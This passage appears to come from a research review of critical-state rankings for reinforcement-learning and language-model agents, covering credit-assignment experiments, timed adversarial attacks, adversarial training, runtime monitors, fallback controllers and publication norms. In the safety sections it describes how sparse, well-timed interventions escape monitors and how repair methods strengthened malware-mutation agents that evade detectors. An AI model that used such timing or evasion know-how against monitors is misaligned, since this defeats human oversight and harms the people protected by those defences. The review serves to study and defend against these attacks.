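Atrey, Clary and Jensen raised doubts about untested explanations before EDGE. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), they reviewed how researchers used saliency maps to explain agents and found that the conclusions were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They proposed testing such conclusions by changing the game itself and checking whether the agent responded as predicted. After trying this with three kinds of saliency map in Atari games, they recommended using the maps to suggest ideas, not to explain behaviour.

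EDGE and StateMask answer part of this objection because their fidelity tests intervene in the game. But an intervention also needs the right comparison, as *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) shows for methods that score the individual steps of language-model agents. Zhang took 30 failed episodes of an agent doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and used different scores to select the steps at which to try another action. One score was based on how confident the model had been at each step, and the least confident step was selected. Another used knowledge of how the episode ended. At each selected step, Zhang tried four alternative actions in 16 replays each, then tested the most successful one on new replays.

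At steps chosen by either score, trying a new action succeeded 8.54 percentage points more often than repeating the original one. Zhang also applied the same procedure at randomly chosen steps, and the scores' advantage over those was only 3.33 points, with an uncertainty interval from −2.1 to 13.3. The experiment therefore shows that trying other actions helps, but not that the scores choose better steps at which to try them. Because it covered only 30 failures, the scores could still have a useful advantage.

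Zhang also measured how well replays can identify important steps, using two independent sets of replays of the same 172 steps, with 16 replays of each action per set. The sizes of the effects correlated fairly well between the two sets (0.74), but their order much less so (a rank correlation of 0.33). Zhang could be confident for only three of the 172 steps that the original action was better or worse than the average alternative. EDGE's patch, by comparison, stored a set of random moves after a single winning replay.

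Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, tested a different use of important steps. Their language-model agents handled simulated customer-service requests and received a reward based on the final state of a database. The researchers used the same episodes to update the model in three ways: spreading credit for the result over every turn, concentrating it on turns where the database moved closer to the goal, or concentrating it on random turns.

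Before training, the model scored 0.522 on new tasks. Spreading the credit raised this to 0.563, while concentrating it on progress turns gave 0.510 and on random turns 0.513. The results showed no benefit from choosing the right turns, although the uncertainty is too large to rule out a modest one. Zhou and colleagues recommend including random turns as a control whenever researchers claim that a method benefits from its choice of steps.

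They explain the result by where progress becomes visible. In 98% of episodes, all the measurable progress came in a single turn, usually the final change to the database. But a successful episode needed five to eight tool calls, and most of the earlier ones only looked up information. An agent can't exchange a customer's order without finding it first, yet finding it changes nothing in the database. The turn where progress appears is therefore a poor guide to the turns that made it possible, and EDGE has the same problem.

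Chen and colleagues found something similar in the missing-detail problem. When they kept one reward for the whole conversation and varied only which turns they trained, accuracy stayed near its starting level whether they trained every turn, the earlier turn, the later turn or a random one. Accuracy improved more when they also gave the selected turn its own reward.

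## What the findings mean for safety

A ranking of an agent's critical states is "dual-use" because people can use it either to make the agent fail or to protect it. Whether it helps attackers more than defenders depends on what each can already do without it.

### Who gains more from a ranking

One reason for concern is that an attacker may have to do very little. Random moves at a tenth of the steps were enough against the StateMask Pong agent, as was a single steering action in TORCS. Fewer interventions also give a monitor fewer chances to notice the attack. Finding the critical states is fairly easy too, since EDGE needs only recordings, and Cheng and colleagues assume only access to the agent's observations and the ability to query its actions. The code for both StateMask and *RICE* is public.

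One argument for reassurance is that developers can find the critical states before attackers do, because they have the weights, a simulator they can reset and plenty of time before release. Most of the demonstrated attacks also need much more than a ranking of states. EDGE, StateMask and the video-based method override the victim's actions, and ARCS needs a simulated copy of the victim. An attacker with that much control could do damage without the ranking.

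That last argument is weaker than it looks. A ranking is most useful to an attacker who has some control but can't use it often without being noticed. A copy of the victim may also be easy to get, since StateMask used several agents downloaded from public collections. Anyone who downloads an agent that runs in a public simulator has almost everything its developer has.

Better access also doesn't guarantee better results. A well-trained agent has little to correct at its critical states, so its developer may gain more from guarding those states than from retraining the agent there.

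### Repair can strengthen a harmful agent

In these experiments, repairing an agent only means getting it to collect more reward, which doesn't necessarily make it safer. *RICE* improved two agents with harmful goals (malware mutation and selfish mining) as well as one that defends a computer network.

Here the agent is the attacker rather than the target. Whoever builds an offensive agent has its weights and can reset its simulator, and these advantages now work against safety. The explanation also seemed to matter more in these two tasks than in the robot benchmarks.

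*RICE* acknowledges in its impact statement that tasks such as malware mutation raise ethical concerns. It calls such tasks standard practice in security research, because developers can strengthen malware detectors by training them on the mutated samples. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but the reported results measure how often the agent evaded a detector and don't show that any detector improved.

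Other papers discuss misuse less directly. Cheng and colleagues list adversarial attacks among the uses of StateMask but don't mention them in their impact statement. Instead, they discuss the risk that improving agents could magnify the harm done by biased or unfair ones, and respond that explanations can also help people understand and reduce that harm. They may have seen the attacks mainly as a test of the explanations. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents a powerful attack along with a defence, but according to its impact statement, no consequence needs highlighting.

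*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to tell human supervisors when an agent most needs watching. Its impact statement covers only the benefits, although the paper also describes how attackers use similar measures to time their attacks.

### Training against well-timed attacks

One way to protect an agent is adversarial training, in which it practises while under attack. The Wolfpack paper's defence, called WALL, concentrates those attacks on critical steps. It uses the attack's own model to predict the reduction in Q value from attacking now or at any of the next 19 steps. The probability of attacking now is:

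P = exp(D₀/T) / (exp(D₀/T) + exp(D₁/T) + … + exp(D₁₉/T))

D₀ is the predicted reduction from attacking now, D₁ from attacking one step later, and so on. A lower temperature T concentrates the attacks more on the worst moments. With two candidate moments whose predicted reductions are 2 and 1, the more damaging one has an 88% chance of being attacked at T = 0.5 and a 52% chance at T = 10.

The Wolfpack team took StarCraft II agents already trained for 1 million steps and trained them for another 3 million under different kinds of attack. The table shows average percentage win rates over six scenarios. The evolved attacks come from an earlier method that targets one agent at a time.

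| Training | No attack | Random attacks | Evolved attacks | Wolfpack attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Under random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

WALL made the teams far more robust without reducing their normal performance. Teams trained with WALL also withstood random attacks better than teams trained on random attacks. Some of WALL's advantage comes from how it chooses targets and actions, but in two scenarios, randomising only the timing of the training attacks, without changing their number, also made the resulting teams less robust.

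WALL required three times the original amount of training, plus the prediction model. It may also depend on teamwork. In the paper's example, the other team members learned to protect those under attack, but a single agent has no teammates to protect it.

Adversarial training doesn't always work well. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) warns that retraining against one strong attack can make an agent more vulnerable to others. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when victims were retrained against three adversarial agents in the same environment, their training did not converge and they became worse at the normal task.

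An attack can be too strong for an agent to learn from. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studies attacks that rearrange objects before an episode begins. An agent that never earns a reward under attack has no success to reinforce, so Wang and Liu first teach it to behave in the altered environment roughly as it did in the original one. They then continue reinforcement learning from a mixture of normal and altered starts, much as RICE mixes normal starts with critical states. In a cooking game, this made agents more robust and also improved their normal performance.

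*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the strength of attacks while training agents. The resulting agents withstood a wider range of attacks than agents trained against attacks of a fixed strength, and still performed well when not attacked. Adjusting the strength may matter most at critical states, where a strong attack can end the episode immediately.

### Monitoring and fallback control

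A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and watch it more closely at critical states. Grushin and colleagues define a state's true criticality as the expected loss in return from taking n random actions in a row from that state. Measuring this takes many simulations from the same state, which is too slow while the agent is working, so they use simulations beforehand to learn how true criticality relates to a measure that is quick to calculate.

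The quick measure comes from the 2017 strategically timed attack, which used it to choose when to attack, and it now helps to decide when to supervise the agent. The system converts the measure into a safety margin, which is the number of random actions the agent can take before its expected loss is likely to exceed a limit the user sets.

In the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of an agent's losses occurred in the 5% of moments with the smallest safety margins. Someone who supervised only those moments could prevent at most about half the losses, and only if they reacted in time and knew a better action.

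The margin is also based on random mistakes, so it can overstate how much deliberate interference an agent can survive. If one steering angle in a hundred causes a crash, a single random action will cause a crash only 1% of the time, but an attacker who can choose the angle will cause one every time.

Grushin and colleagues also point out that earlier tests penalise a ranking for including harmless states but tend to ignore the critical states it misses. An attacker needs only a few good targets, so these omissions matter more to a defender, who leaves every missed state unguarded. A ranking that is good enough for an attack may therefore be too incomplete for a defence.

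Once a monitor detects danger, a simpler controller can take over. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to a simulated car merging onto a highway, without retraining the agent. If the agent's chosen action breaks the safety condition, the system instead takes the action with the lowest predicted risk of coming too close to another vehicle.

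The more often a fallback takes over, the less useful the agent is. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes an agent that manages an electricity network and hands over to a conventional optimisation program when uncertainty is high. The researchers set the threshold to miss about one in ten critical states in the calibration data. The fallback then closed 94.0% of the gap in safety costs at critical states, but it ran in 75.8% of the test episodes. That share may be lower in ordinary operation if the test episodes contained more unfamiliar conditions than usual. Still, a fallback that runs this often removes much of the reason for having the agent.

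Stopping the agent is simpler, but *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) acknowledges that it sacrifices task completion for safety.

An alarm is also useless if it comes too late. *RESCUE* (2026) tests robot monitors by returning the robot to saved moments from a failed run and trying every available intervention from each one. This shows how late an intervention can still succeed, and whether its benefits outweigh its downsides. Monitors based on critical states need the same test, especially if they use a method such as EDGE, which can give a high rank to a step where it is already too late to act.

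### Defences that guard every step

The attacks by EDGE and StateMask replace the agent's actions, so protecting the action channel would stop them directly. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) tested such a defence on a simulated quadcopter. A small network called the monitor sits between the flight controller and the motors. At every step, it receives a command that an attacker may have altered and estimates the controller's original command.

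In training, a "teacher" version first learns to correct commands using full information about each simulated attack. A "student" version then learns to produce the same corrections from the aircraft's recent movements and actions, because it won't have that information during a real attack.

The table shows the percentage of missions completed. ARMOR is an earlier defence designed for attacks on sensors. The four commands are pitch, roll, thrust and gain.

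| Attack | Ordinary controller | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command (average of four) | 40.5 | 50 | 95 |
| All four commands | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| New commands, after training on pitch attacks | – | 49 | 77 |
| New commands, after training on gain attacks | – | 31 | 74 |

ASGARD also reached the same maximum reward as the ordinary controller when there was no attack. But Salehi and Pattabiraman tested only one type of aircraft, in simulation, and assumed that the attacker could not alter the monitor. Their attacks could last from one to two and a half minutes. They did not test a brief attack timed for a critical moment, which would give the monitor less time to recognise the problem.

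*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense against observation attacks that passes every observation a driving agent receives through three filters and averages the results. In a highway simulation, an FGSM attack reduced the agent's average reward from 30.63 to 5.87, and the filters raised it to 18.38. The attack increased the collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50, and the filters reduced it to 0.09. However, the attacker designed the perturbations for the unfiltered agent, so one who knew about the filters might do better.

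Neither defence needs a ranking, because a small network or filter can run at every step. A ranking is more useful when protection is best used sparingly, as with human supervision or a fallback controller that does the task less well.

### Would the attacker just move elsewhere?

If a defender guards only the known critical states, an attacker can look for the best unguarded states to target. None of these studies tested this directly.

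How much these findings matter for safety probably depends on how quickly importance falls down the ranking. In Pong, attacking EDGE's top ten steps did almost all the damage, so guarding a few steps might be enough. In Kick-And-Defend, attacking the next ten steps as well added more damage than the first ten had caused, so guarding only the first ten could leave an attacker with many good targets.

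The closest experimental evidence comes from the Wolfpack paper's tests of WALL's temperature setting, T. With a very low T, the training attacks fell on only a few steps, and the resulting teams were less robust to attacks with more varied timing. Spreading the training attacks almost evenly also worked less well, and T = 0.5 gave the best results. This suggests that a defence should favour critical states without ignoring the rest. However, the evidence concerns retraining, and a monitor or fallback might behave differently.

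A fairly simple direct test would be to guard the top 5% of states, let the attacker rerank the rest, and measure the damage under the same attack budget. Guarding a random 5% would be the control.

Another approach is to reduce the number of critical states that need guarding. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the problem as a game in which the victim chooses a policy expecting the attacker to respond as well as possible. In a small grid world, the resulting policy avoided the unsafe region entirely. According to the paper, even an optimal defence may fail against a very powerful attacker, so victims still need to detect attacks.

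### What to publish

People who find a flaw in software usually tell the maker first, then publish once it is fixed or a deadline has passed. Researchers who study attacks on machine-learning systems often publish their methods and code openly, with tests on research models. Explanation methods fit this open approach, while a ranking of a deployed agent's critical states is closer to a report of a specific software flaw.

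Withholding the methods would achieve little now that the code for StateMask and RICE is public. Publication has also exposed weaknesses. It let Cheng and colleagues show that EDGE's patch did not replicate, and it let the researchers who developed the video-based method add the random control missing from EDGE's attack.

A ranking of a deployed agent's critical states would mainly help attackers who can't produce one themselves. The developer should see it first, and there is seldom a good reason to publish the details. The same applies to a mask network trained on that agent, because the network can score any state it receives.

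The comparison with software flaws is limited because a software flaw can usually be fixed, whereas the moment when the ball reaches the paddle will stay critical however well the agent plays. Waiting for a fix could therefore keep a ranking of states secret forever. A more practical condition for publication would be that the developer has tested a defence at the critical states or withdrawn the agent.

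The transfer experiments in Pong suggest that retraining might also make an old ranking less dangerous. But the detector trained on several agents still worked well in those experiments, so publishing rankings for many similar agents could reveal more than publishing just one.

For offensive agents, the improved agent is the most sensitive item, but researchers can publish a repair method and its success rates without releasing that agent.
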